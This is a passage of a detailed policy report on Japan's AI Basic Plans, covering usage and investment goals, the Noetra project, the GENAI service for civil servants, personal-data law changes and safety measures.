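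The panel had not agreed on who should do the monitoring. On 5 December Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor, argued that AI touches too many fields for an expert panel that met only occasionally to set good KPIs. He wanted a permanent government body to do it. Murakami opposed any new organisation because Japan has too few specialists to staff one. She preferred better cooperation between existing organisations. The adopted plan is closer to her view. The Headquarters does the monitoring, and the panel advises it, with separate groups for particular subjects.

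The panel also had not settled which countries to compare Japan with. Fukuoka thought comparisons with the United States and China were unrealistic and suggested Britain, Germany, France and South Korea. His choice would make Japan's usage rate harder to compare using existing data, because the communications ministry's survey covers only Germany among those four.

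## The 1 trillion yen goal and the case that wider use builds Japanese AI

The 1 trillion yen (about $6.4 billion) in the reported draft was to come from companies. Jiji Press linked it to research and development, including projects to secure staff, help Japan's AI industry expand into emerging markets and improve research infrastructure. Kyodo News reported that the government would encourage the investment by developing AI infrastructure, and also mentioned data centres, electricity and communications.

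The two versions are compatible. In the adopted plan, the Cabinet Office puts staff, overseas expansion and data centres under one policy, "Create AI", and promises to attract private money for both research and infrastructure. But the difference affects how hard the goal is to reach, because data centres use up money much faster than research teams.

Neither agency gave a deadline or said how much companies were already investing. Without a starting figure, nobody can tell how much of the investment government measures attract and how much companies would have spent anyway. Neither report limited the goal to Japanese companies, so foreign firms' spending in Japan might count.

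### Other sums of 1 trillion yen

Three other sums of about the same size came up between December 2025 and April 2026, and they are easy to confuse with the 1 trillion yen goal.

| When it became public | Amount | Whose money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | About 1 trillion yen | Companies | Research or infrastructure |
| 19 December 2025 | More than 1 trillion yen "for the time being" | The state | AI measures in general |
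| 21 December 2025 | About 1 trillion yen over five years | The state | AI developed in Japan |
| April 2026 | 1 trillion yen over five years | Not specified | AI for science |

The sum that Prime Minister Takaichi announced on 19 December probably includes the aid for Japanese AI that became known two days later. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed the sum for science and also wanted to train more than 3,000 specialists, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*.

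The aid for Japanese AI most resembles the investment goal because it also pays companies to develop AI. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* forecast that the economy ministry would set aside around 300 billion yen for the first year. On 30 June 2026 the ministry chose a group that includes SoftBank, and the group could receive up to 1 trillion yen in total, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) reported that the first payment had grown to 387.3 billion yen.

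The money goes to Noetra, a new company with 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. The investors' own money could count towards the private investment goal, but the state's aid could not.

Noetra's project accounts for 77 percent of the state's AI budget for fiscal 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's budget summary, the total rose from 196.9 billion yen the year before to 502.7 billion. Without the money for Noetra, it would have fallen to about 115 billion. The two years may not be fully comparable, because the earlier total includes top-ups to existing funds.

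### How the government hopes to attract private money

Both plans rely on tax relief for research and capital investment. This helps only companies that spend their own money, and it is worth most to those that make a profit, so it suits Sony better than a start-up that expects years of losses.

The government can also use the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, under which it designates essential goods and services, including chips and cloud computing, and can subsidise companies that invest in supplying them from Japan. The economy ministry subsidises AI developers directly through a programme called GENIAC, which helps them pay for computing power to train models, as the ministry and its funding agency NEDO explained at a briefing in February 2026. Smaller companies can get subsidies for adopting AI tools, which gives developers more customers.

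Finally, the government can buy AI. In the first plan it promised to create public demand for AI robots, and in the second it wants to start the cycle of use and development by buying early. A government contract makes it easier for a company to borrow or raise money.

But Japanese start-ups struggle to win these government contracts, according to the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group that commented on the draft second plan in June 2026. JANE blamed excessive technical requirements, demands for a track record, single-year budgets and a preference for buying software outright. It wanted ministries to start with small trials, pay by results and buy software as an online service. Its members would gain from such changes, but the complaint is plausible, because a start-up can't show a record of government work before it gets its first contract.

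### How large 1 trillion yen is

Companies in Japan have invested more than 100 trillion yen a year at home since about fiscal 2023, up from 80 to 90 trillion. The 1 trillion yen goal is less than 1 percent of one year's total.

The 1 trillion yen goal, about $6.4 billion, looks larger when compared with the money that AI companies raise. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. If Japan attracted $6.4 billion in a single year, it would exceed the British figure but remain well below the Chinese one. Spread over five years, it would be only $1.3 billion a year.

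The government admits in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that the gap in private investment between Japan and growing countries widened up to 2025. It adds that investment is rising sharply even in some countries with smaller economies.

The 1 trillion yen goal is small compared with spending on data centres. In January 2024, almost two years before the draft, Amazon's cloud division announced that it would invest 2.26 trillion yen in Japan by 2027. If that kind of spending counts, a single American company had already promised more than twice the goal. The goal could be demanding if only research counts. A government that wants to depend less on foreign technology would presumably prefer research, but neither news report makes clear which spending the government meant.

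### The projections for 2040

Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) that the government hoped the second plan would include the investment target Takaichi had asked for. The closest that plan comes to a target is a footnote with three large projections, and the footnote's English translation is wrong.

The Cabinet Office's Japanese text lists 23.1 trillion yen of investment for vertical AI, which developers build for one industry or type of work; 10.5 trillion for physical AI, which controls robots and other machines; and 68.0 trillion for semiconductors. The English footnote appears to describe all three figures as investment in semiconductors.

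The source of the footnote confirms the Japanese version. Japan's Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額*, a paper for a government meeting on 24 June 2026, lists the figures separately and adds one for data centres. They are totals for the whole period, so the yearly averages are much smaller:

| Area | Public and private investment | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical AI | 23.1 trillion yen to fiscal 2040 | 1.5 trillion yen |
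| Physical AI, especially robots | 10.5 trillion yen to fiscal 2040 | 0.7 trillion yen |
| Semiconductors for physical AI systems | 68.0 trillion yen to fiscal 2040 | 4.5 trillion yen |
| Cloud services, data centres and batteries | 32.7 trillion yen to fiscal 2035 | 3.3 trillion yen |

Officials arrived at these figures mainly by asking large companies what they planned to invest and adding up the answers. For later years, and for fields with many smaller companies, they extrapolated from market growth. They also assumed that the government would provide the subsidies and other support it had planned.

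This method probably produces high numbers. Companies that hope for subsidies have a reason to give high forecasts, and few can know what they will invest in 2038. The officials describe the figures as current assumptions that they will refine. The totals also mix public and private money, so no one can tell from them whether companies have invested the 1 trillion yen.

### The argument from use to development

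The usage goals and the investment goal rest on the same argument. In both plans the government hopes for a "virtuous cycle" in which the use of AI leads to its development. The argument has four steps:

1. Japan develops too little AI partly because it uses too little.
2. Wider use of AI would produce data and demand.
3. Japanese developers would use these to make better products.
4. Better Japanese AI would persuade more people to use it, and the cycle would start again.

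If one step fails, the goal would do little for Japan's AI industry, though it may still be worthwhile because AI helps the people who use it.

### Does low use hold back development?

In its first plan, the government called the slow adoption of AI "a major bottleneck" for AI development in Japan. It reasoned that basic research and practical use are unusually close in this field. This is plausible because developers learn a lot from seeing where their products fail.

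In the communications ministry's survey, the two leading developers of AI, the United States and China, also had the highest usage rates. This seems to support the idea that wider use helps a country develop AI, but people there may use AI more because domestic companies offered good services early. Germany had not become a leading developer even though its usage rate was more than twice Japan's in early 2025.

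In its second plan, the government also says Japan needs more computing power, electricity, skilled people and data. Only the data, and perhaps some of the skills, would come from having more users.

The share of people in Japan who had used generative AI more than doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, so a better test of whether use drives development is now under way. If it does, Japanese AI companies should start to benefit in 2026 and 2027. The effect will be harder to isolate because Noetra and other companies will be receiving large subsidies at the same time.

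The budget suggests that officials don't rely on the cycle either. In fiscal 2026 the government set aside 455.9 billion yen for creating AI and 43.8 billion for using it. Even without Noetra's project, the budget for creating AI would be larger than the budget for using it.

### What data and demand would wider use produce?

The economy ministry showed the expected effects in a diagram for a March 2026 meeting. In it, digital services send data back to AI model developers and create demand for computing equipment, whose makers adapt their designs to the services.

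The effect on demand is easier to accept, because more users need more computing power even if many of them use free versions.

The value of the data depends on what people use AI for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives a robot maker nothing useful. In the second plan, the government mainly wants workplace data, including the "tacit knowledge" that experienced workers have never written down. Vertical AI would record this knowledge, and robots would later act on it. In a shipyard, for example, software might learn how skilled workers judge a weld, and a machine could then do some of the welding.

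The share of people who have ever used AI is a poor measure of progress towards building Japanese AI. If every retired person in Japan tried a chatbot once, that share would rise a great deal, but shipyards would have no more data. A few hundred factories that carefully recorded their work would help Japanese developers far more, yet barely change the share.

### Who gets the data and the money?

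The argument's most doubtful assumption is that Japanese developers would benefit from the extra use. When someone in Osaka uses ChatGPT, the conversation and any subscription fee go to OpenAI in the United States. Japanese companies also increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the technology news site DIGITIMES.

Wider use could therefore increase Japan's digital deficit, the amount by which its payments abroad for digital services exceed its earnings from them. Economists usually calculate it from the balance of payments, by adding up computer services, copyright fees and a category of consulting that includes online advertising. The deficit was between 6 and 7 trillion yen in 2024. Reducing it was also an aim of the government's first plan, so the usage goals could work against that aim.

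By a rough calculation, household use alone would add little to the deficit. Raising use from 26.7 to 80 percent of the population would add about 65 million users. If one in ten of them paid a foreign company $20 a month, Japan would pay about 240 billion yen more a year, or roughly 4 percent of the deficit. Companies would probably add more, because they buy subscriptions for whole departments and pay for AI that runs inside their own software.

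Some uses of foreign models avoid this effect. Some developers, including Alibaba, publish models that anyone can download. A Japanese company that runs one on its own computers can keep its data in Japan and pays the developer no subscription fee, but it still depends on the developer for the next version.

A larger digital deficit isn't necessarily a loss for Japan. A company that pays 1 million yen for a foreign service and saves working time worth 3 million yen is better off, and so is the country. Japan also imports nearly all its oil, but that isn't a reason for people to stop driving. On this view, the government should encourage people to use the best AI available, wherever it comes from.

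The stronger case for Japanese AI is security. A foreign supplier could raise its prices, change its terms or lose its own government's permission to sell abroad, and a ministry or power company that depended on it would have few alternatives. The government plans to revise its three main national security documents in late 2026. They will call for less reliance on foreign AI, and for Japan to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

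### Would better Japanese AI attract more users?

The ministry's survey gives little reason to expect this among the general public. Fewer than one in five non-users cited a lack of attractive services. Larger groups saw no need for AI or didn't know how to use it, and a better Japanese model would not directly help them.

The effect could be larger at work. A hospital or a bank may avoid using AI because general chatbots lack information about its procedures, or because it doesn't want to send records abroad. Japanese AI that solved those problems could bring in new users, but many of them would already have tried a chatbot at home and so would already be included in the usage rate.

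### Japanese models in government and industry

The government's first response to the worry about foreign AI is to use Japanese models itself. In the second plan, it promises "active use" of them in GENAI, the service the Digital Agency built for government employees. GENAI covers 180,000 employees, so it could give a Japanese developer a valuable first customer and a good deal of feedback. But it is a small source of income, because those employees are only about 0.15 percent of the population.

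Noetra is the much larger bet. As NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) explains, the company plans to build its technology in stages:

- **From fiscal 2026:** a model that understands Japanese well and can reason and follow instructions.
- **By fiscal 2028:** a model that handles text, images, video and sound together.
- **By fiscal 2030:** AI that understands physical space and can work in real environments.

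The economy ministry first wants this project to produce a model with about the same basic performance as the open models that Japanese companies already use. Those models will have improved by the time Noetra reaches that level, so companies will need another reason to switch. One reason could be that, according to DIGITIMES, the Japanese model is meant to run in industrial systems without a foreign cloud service.

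Noetra will still depend on the United States for its chips. It plans to build a computing centre with about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. Construction should start in April 2027 and the centre open in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use computers run by providers in Japan.

The government seeks a more limited kind of independence than making everything at home. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) calls for a shift from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty". The government uses "AI Sovereignty" in its own plan to mean that Japan can choose which AI to use, avoids relying too much on any one country or company, and makes things that other countries need in return. Switching between several foreign models would partly achieve this, but it would not create a Japanese AI industry, which is what wider use is supposed to do.

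### Industry-specific AI and shared data

Officials have a better answer for vertical AI. *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, METI, argues that competition in AI is changing. Developers have so far competed mainly by training ever larger models on text from the web. Officials expect success to depend more on combining AI with data from factories, hospitals, building sites and other workplaces, where they believe Japan is strong.

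If they are right, foreign companies' lead in chatbots matters less. OpenAI can't download a Japanese shipyard's records from the web. The owner can decide who gets them, and could choose a Japanese developer.

But a Japanese company can build a specialised product on an American model, in which case part of each customer's payment goes abroad. Foreign developers can also offer the shipyard a good product in exchange for its data. Japan's strength in machinery doesn't guarantee success either. In July 2026 slides on humanoid robots, Japan's Cabinet Office listed nine notable models, of which five were American, three Chinese and one Norwegian.

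Workplace data is also hard to collect because companies store it in different formats and have good reasons to keep it from competitors. The government therefore wants to build platforms on which organisations can exchange data, agree on technical standards and protect trade secrets from leaking abroad. This seems more likely to help Japanese developers than getting even more people to use chatbots. Its success will depend on whether companies think they gain more from sharing than they lose.

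### The 2026 change to the personal data law

Some of the most useful data is about people, and Japanese law generally requires their consent before an organisation passes it on. The government has relaxed this rule. The text of the second plan that ministers approved on 10 July 2026 still referred to the change as a bill, but the English version, dated 14 July, cites it as Act No. 56 of 2026.

Under the new law, an organisation can give personal data to another without people's consent if the recipient uses it only to produce statistics, or for AI development that officials can class as similar to producing statistics. The reasoning is that a developer wants the patterns in a million medical records, not details about any one patient. The law also introduces financial penalties for breaking these conditions.

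The bill would let developers use medical and criminal records without individual consent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns*). Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, defended it by warning that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it failed to keep up. A country that could not build its own AI would depend on other countries' systems and rules.

A good practical argument for the change is that a hospital with decades of records can't ask every former patient for permission, and some have died. If it used only the records of those who replied, the data might leave out the oldest and sickest people, and an AI system trained on it could work badly for them.

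But the comparison with statistics is limited, because AI models sometimes memorise and reproduce parts of their training data, whereas a table of average blood pressure reveals nothing about a particular patient. The records can also leak before training begins, since the developer needs a copy. A person with a psychiatric diagnosis or an old conviction could lose a job or a relationship because of a leak, and a penalty paid by the developer would not undo that. People told their doctors about their illnesses to get treatment, and under the new rule they may never learn that a company has used the information for something else.

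The "AI colony" warning doesn't address these objections. It is also unclear how much the change would help Japanese companies. The government's second plan describes the exemption as depending on how a developer uses the data and doesn't mention the developer's nationality. If foreign companies can use the exemption too, they could improve their own products with Japanese records.

Much now depends on the detailed rules that the Personal Information Protection Commission has to prepare. JANE complained in June that companies could not tell exactly when the exemption would apply or which violations would lead to penalties, and it feared that they would avoid even legitimate uses of data. Clear rules also matter to patients, because the commission will use them to set how closely a project must resemble statistics before a hospital can hand over patients' records without asking them.

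## What the government did to get more people using AI

The government started with its own employees, an approach it calls "leading by example". In May 2025 the Digital Agency, which runs shared computer systems for the ministries, opened its generative AI service, GENAI, to its staff of about 1,200. A year later it began a trial for about 180,000 people across all ministries. The agency has published figures on how many of them use the service, so GENAI is a useful test of how many people use AI when they get it for free.

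### What GENAI does

Employees open GENAI in a web browser and choose from more than 40 applications, according to the Digital Agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). Some are general, such as chat, translation and transcription. Others are for ministry work, such as searching the government's past answers in the Diet, researching laws, and answering questions about the travel expenses system. Another converts spreadsheets formatted to look good in print into tables that a computer can process.

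Officials can use GENAI with internal documents that they can't safely paste into a public chatbot. If their ministry's rules allow it, they can enter information up to the middle of the government's three levels of confidentiality. The processing takes place in Japan, and the agency's contracts forbid model suppliers from training on what employees type.

The chat models are American. In August 2025, employees could choose from Amazon's Nova Lite and two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some complained that the models were older and weaker than the AI they used privately. By late May 2026, the agency had replaced the two Claude models with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

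This is a weak point in the second plan, where the government presents GENAI as an example of AI Sovereignty. The Digital Agency is now testing Japanese alternatives. It chose five models from 15 applications, partly with a 50-question test that the applicants first saw on the day. The five came from NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes the next step, a series of comparisons from September to November 2026 in which employees pick the answer they prefer without knowing which model wrote it.

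The agency plans to buy the best Japanese models starting in fiscal 2027. But it also wants to choose models by performance, wherever they come from, so it may well keep the American ones.

### From 1,200 employees to 180,000

Nineteen ministries and agencies began trials of Gennai, the government's AI service, in January 2026. According to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), the police agency, the environment ministry and the Cabinet Office had the service by the end of March, and the finance and foreign ministries by the end of May. On 29 May about 100,000 people had access, roughly the number Prime Minister Takaichi had asked for in December. The other 80,000, including staff of the defence, education, health and economy ministries, were to follow from June.

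The 180,000 include all headquarters staff, some employees in regional offices, and staff of the Supreme Court and the lower house of the Diet. Japan has roughly 290,000 national civil servants, according to Digital Today, so a large minority will still not have the service.

Many employees could already use AI at work before GENAI. According to the Digital Agency's *各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), every ministry had some generative AI at the end of 2025, and 18 of 25 had made it available throughout the organisation.

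In its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, the government set aside 4.4 billion yen for the project, or about 24,000 yen for each of the 180,000 employees. The money also pays for training, a help desk, new applications and a digital copy of almost 80 years of the official gazette.

GENAI is due to move from a trial to full use in fiscal 2027, and each ministry will have to pay for it. The Digital Agency's *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026) limits use to the number of employees for whom a ministry has secured funding, so access could shrink. A ministry short of money would probably drop the people who rarely log in, which would raise the share of account holders who use GENAI without adding any users.

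### Who has access and who uses it

The best data cover GENAI's first three months inside the Digital Agency, because they come from the system's own records. From May to July 2025, about 950 of the agency's 1,200 employees, or roughly 80 percent, tried GENAI, but only about 350, or 29 percent, used it in an average week. The Digital Agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025) also shows that 184 people used it at least 100 times, 178 used it fewer than five times, and half of the section chiefs never used it.

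Total uses of GENAI fell from 6,907 in the week of 26 May to 3,916 in the week of 21 July. The number of users was almost the same in both weeks (350 and 351), so each person was using it less often on average. The agency suggested several possible reasons, including staff transfers, busy periods and employees becoming more skilled.

These results come from an agency that is responsible for digital technology and hires many specialists from private companies, so other ministries might do worse.

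For those ministries the agency ran an online survey from 21 August to 18 September 2026, and 6,439 employees replied. The news site 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) gives the results:

| Use of GENAI | Employees | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every day | 669 | 10.4% |
| Three or four times a week | 711 | 11.0% |
| Once or twice a week | 1,698 | 26.4% |
| Hardly ever | 1,687 | 26.2% |
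| Registered but never used it | 325 | 5.0% |
| Not registered | 1,349 | 21.0% |

About 48 percent used GENAI every week, and 74 percent had tried it, assuming that everyone who answered "hardly ever" had used it at least once. So the share who had tried this service was below the 80 percent that the government wants for the whole population, even though these office workers' employer gives them AI and encourages them to use it.

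The real shares are probably even lower, because fewer than 4 percent of the 180,000 employees replied, and people who like a tool are more likely to answer questions about it. This effect can be large. When the Digital Agency surveyed its own staff in 2025, 73 percent of the 110 people who replied said they used GENAI daily or several times a week, but the system's records for the preceding months showed that only 29 percent of the staff used it in an average week.

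Japan's Cabinet Office writes in the second plan that 180,000 government employees are advancing the use of AI through GENAI, but that is the number who were due to get access. If the survey were representative, about 86,000 of them would be using it every week. The agency could replace this estimate with a count from its dashboard, which tracks use.

### Why some employees don't use it

The agency asked the 3,361 employees who hardly or never used GENAI for their reasons, and they could choose more than one:

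- 35 percent didn't know how to use it.
- 30 percent regularly used another AI service.
- 28 percent saw no need for it in their work.
- 16 percent said the nature of their job left no need or role for AI.

Only 53 people said that their manager or organisation didn't recommend it.

The share who didn't know how to use AI is close to the 38.8 percent that the communications ministry found among non-users in the general public in early 2026. Government employees have free access, a help desk and a guide written for beginners, but many still don't know what to do with a chatbot. Employees who rarely used GENAI or hadn't registered often asked for training in the basics, which the agency has promised to provide.

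Much of the agency's newer work is more useful to people who already like AI. On 20 October 2026 it began adding AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, according to 春夏冬's *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (2026). In November it held its first workshop for employees who wanted to build their own agents. 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026) reported 34 participants and about 20 advisers from AI companies. These projects may save more time than basic chat, but they will bring in few new users.

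### How much time GENAI saves

The agency estimates that GENAI saves users an average of 1.83 hours a week, just under 5 percent of a civil servant's standard working week. It asked the 3,078 weekly users to choose a range, such as one to three hours, and used the middle of each range to calculate the average. About 54 percent reported saving at least an hour. Another 35 percent noticed almost no difference, and a few said their work took longer.

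Nobody timed the work, so the figure depends on employees' impressions. It also leaves out everyone who uses GENAI less than once a week. If those employees saved nothing, the average for all 6,439 respondents would be about 52 minutes.

Even so, the service is probably worth its cost. If an employee's time costs the state 3,000 yen an hour, 24,000 yen pays for eight hours. An employee who saved ten minutes a week would save that much time within a year.

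Users most often said that GENAI helped them produce a first draft quickly. Many also found it easier to learn about an unfamiliar field or find information in long documents. One user wrote that an office was finishing guidelines in about three months without a contractor, down from six months to a year. But 949 users had received inaccurate or unreliable answers, and 627 had spent time correcting or reworking the output.

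Some employees worried that managers would give them the work of colleagues who couldn't or wouldn't use AI. This could discourage others from learning to use it.

### What 180,000 users add to the national rate

GENAI can hardly change the national usage rate, because the 180,000 employees it covers are 0.15 percent of Japan's population and 0.24 percent of people aged 20 to 69. A communications ministry survey of 1,030 people would include two or three of them on average.

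The real effect is smaller because many of these employees had already used a chatbot. If 58.8 percent had, the same share as in the ministry's survey of early 2026, and three quarters of the rest tried GENAI, the service would create about 55,000 new users and raise the national rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Going from 58.8 to 80 percent would take about 16 million more users among people aged 20 to 69 alone.

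GENAI also cannot explain the jump from 26.7 to 58.8 percent, because only the Digital Agency and some trial users had the service when the communications ministry measured the higher rate.

The government hopes for two indirect effects. Officials who understand AI should be better at helping the industries they oversee adopt it, and the public should see that AI can be trustworthy. The first is plausible, because a health official who uses AI every day may notice sooner that a rule makes it needlessly hard for hospitals to use it. Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, gave the public an example in May 2026 when he told the upper house that GENAI had drafted the answer he was giving. This may have made some listeners trust AI more and others trust it less. The agency's usage figures don't show either effect.

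### Local governments

Japan's local governments employ about 2.8 million people, more than 15 times as many as GENAI is meant to reach. Even if none of them used AI now and all of them started, the national rate would rise by only about two percentage points. But these employees deal with residents directly, so they could show AI to people who never meet a ministry official.

In the first plan, the Cabinet Office gave the communications ministry the task of spreading good examples of AI use among local governments, but did not state a budget for it. The ministry publishes a guidebook that explains how to introduce AI, what to watch out for and how some local governments already use it. The guidebook is useful to a city with an IT department, but a village where one person looks after all the computers may not have time to follow it.

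On 24 April 2026, the Digital Agency published part of the program code for GENAI, the government's AI service, which anyone can use and change for free. It announced this in *Release of Government AI "GENAI" as Open Source Software (OSS)*. A city, or a company working for it, can use the code to build a similar service. The agency plans to add AI agents to the free version in February 2027.

The code is free, but running it isn't. A local government still has to pay for cloud computing and for access to a model, and the gazette and other shared data are not included. In September 2026 the agency gave a study group on local government a list of further obstacles:

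- Local governments work on a separate network with its own security restrictions.
- They have different rules on confidential information and different login systems.
- They need other applications. A tool for answering questions in the Diet is no use to a city hall, which deals with welfare, local taxes and schools.
- If the state provided the AI models as well, somebody would have to work out how to divide the bill.

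The agency told the group that organisations had already built services with the code, but gave no number.

### Small and medium-sized companies

Small and medium-sized companies employ about 70 percent of Japan's private-sector workers, so a measure that worked for them could add millions of users. The government's main tool in the first plan is a subsidy for adopting digital technology and AI. The economy ministry has run the scheme since 2017, originally for IT in general, and added AI to its name in 2026. Its standard category covers half the price of approved software, up to 4.5 million yen.

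The number of grants would be a poor guide to how many people start using AI because of the scheme, because companies can also spend the subsidy on ordinary business software, such as an accounting program. And employees whose program uses AI to read invoices might still say in the communications ministry's survey that they don't use AI.

The subsidy lowers the cost of AI, but few non-users gave cost as their reason for not using it, which is unsurprising when several good chatbots have free versions. Companies face higher costs than individuals, since they may need to connect AI to their own records. But a small workshop owner who can't see how AI would help the business has no reason to apply for a subsidy that covers half the price. An afternoon with someone who knows both AI and the trade would probably help that owner more.

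### Schools and adult retraining

The education ministry issued its first guidelines on generative AI in schools in July 2023 and revised them in December 2024. They leave most decisions to schools and recommend more caution with younger children.

Schools reach almost every child, more than any other measure can, but they raise the usage rate slowly. About one million people in Japan turn 15 each year. Even if all of them started using AI only because of school lessons, the rate for the whole population would rise by less than one percentage point a year. Many would start without lessons, since people in their 20s already used AI the most in early 2025. The better reason to teach children about AI is to help them use it well, for example by checking its answers, but the usage rate does not measure how well people use it.

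For adults, the government has relied mostly on existing retraining programmes. In October 2022 Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, promised 1 trillion yen over five years for retraining in general. This money is separate from the AI investment goal of the same size. Workers covered by employment insurance can also get back part of their course fees, and since October 2024 the refund has been up to 80 percent for some long vocational courses.

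This suits a clerk who wants to become a programmer, but not someone who has never used a chatbot and needs an hour's help to start. Retired people and most self-employed people can't normally use the insurance scheme.

### Older people

People over 60 are the largest group the government has to persuade to use AI, and its measures reach them least. In its second plan, the government wants "almost all citizens" to use AI routinely and promises to remove differences in use between age groups and regions. This is a clearer commitment than the first plan's "try it first".

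The most suitable programme is older than both plans. Since fiscal 2021 the communications ministry has paid for free classes at phone shops and community centres, where older people learn to use a smartphone and deal with public offices online. These classes come closest to giving many non-users the help they lack, because a teacher sits beside them and answers their questions. But many participants first have to learn to use the phone, and attendance figures would not show how many people went on to use AI.

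The programmes also do not reach some other groups. A 55-year-old homemaker or self-employed taxi driver has no employer to provide AI, left school long ago and is too young for most help aimed at pensioners.

The government could also offer AI help with tasks people can't avoid, such as filing a tax return or applying for nursing care, to give those who see no use for AI a reason to try it. A city hall could do this with the free GENAI code if it solved the problems of cost and security. Staff would have to check the AI's answers carefully, because a mistake could cause an elderly resident to lose a benefit. They would also still have to help people who didn't want to use AI.

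## Safety checks and the criticism that they are too weak

The Japanese government wants to make AI safer partly because AI can harm people and partly because the government believes that frightened people won't use it. In the first plan, the Cabinet Office lists dangers including false answers, discrimination, fraud and cyberattacks, and says they "understandably cause public anxiety". It says that dealing with these dangers is essential to getting people to try AI.

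### Does worry keep people from using AI?

The communications ministry's surveys give this belief little support. The share of non-users who cited security worries had risen by early 2026, but only to 10.4 percent.

About 41 percent of respondents had never used generative AI by then, so worried non-users were roughly 4 percent of everyone surveyed. If safeguards had led all of them to use AI, the usage rate would have been about 63 percent instead of 58.8. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people could choose several reasons and some of the worried non-users may also have seen no need for AI.

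The government's argument is stronger for offices. An employer who fears leaks can bar a whole department from using AI, and the employees might then say in a survey that they have no use for it. Safeguards can also change what people use AI for. Most respondents saw a risk of leaks, so some users probably avoided asking chatbots about their health or money. The usage rate doesn't capture this effect because it counts anyone who has asked a chatbot a single harmless question.

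Elsewhere in the first plan, the government blames low use on people's "insufficient understanding" of what AI does and of its risks. This explanation fits the surveys better, since not knowing how to use AI was a much more common reason for not using it than worry.

The best reason for safeguards is to prevent harm, including harm to people who never use AI. A student whose classmate uses AI to make a fake nude picture of her needs protection even if she has never used a chatbot.

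### The guidelines of 19 December 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) lists ten things everyone should consider, including human dignity, fairness, privacy and innovation. It then gives separate advice to each group:

- **Companies and research institutes** should look for risks such as fraud, reduce harmful output, explain their AI's limits to users and prepare for system failures.
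- **National and local governments** should teach people about AI, keep the basis of their own decisions clear and put an official in charge of AI risks.
- **Citizens** should check the source and accuracy of what AI tells them, and shouldn't use it for slander or disinformation.

How much each organisation should do depends on its size, its role and the risks. The Headquarters did not set a single standard, because the risks of AI and the public's tolerance of them change.

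The guidelines leave a lot open. A company that is asked what data it used to train its AI should respond "as much as possible", and if the data is a trade secret, it should at least consider the request sincerely. A novelist who suspects that a company used her books can ask, but the guidelines give her no right to an answer. Companies should also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as digital watermarks, and use them "as necessary".

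Ministries ask trade bodies to pass the guidelines on. On 3 March 2026, for example, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to inform its members about them. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays can learn from the guidelines that it should watch for wrong answers, but they don't specify how many are too many.

### Investigations and advice under Article 16

Officials started the first two studies under Article 16 before the Headquarters existed and presented the findings in September 2025.

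One was about AI that makes sexual deepfakes. According to the Cabinet Office, such images had become easy to make, and non-profit groups were learning of more cases. The other was about AI in hiring and staff appraisal. Products for interviews, pay reviews and job assignments were already on sale, but only some companies used them. Officials planned to keep gathering information on both subjects and to consider countermeasures with other ministries.

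Four months later, several countries took action over sexualised deepfakes that people had made with Grok, the AI service of Elon Musk's company X. The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026) reported on 16 January that Japan had asked X for immediate improvements. Kimi Onoda, the AI strategy minister, said that X had not replied. Kwaak's *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (2026), published the same day, called Japan's response its sternest warning yet and reported that Japan had threatened "all possible measures".

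Officials had recognised the danger in September, but by January they had gained no new powers. They could investigate and advise X, but the AI Promotion Act did not let them fine the company or make it switch off the image tool. The threat presumably referred to other laws, public pressure or new legislation.

Public pressure can work on X, which has advertisers and a reputation to lose, but it is less likely to work on the makers of small deepfake apps, who may be anonymous or live abroad.

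### What AISI does

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is supposed to provide the technical knowledge behind these measures. The government founded it in February 2024 within a public technology agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies take part. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) describes guides on topics including data quality, AI incident response and red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）* (2026) explains that the institute also released a free evaluation tool with test data in fiscal 2025.

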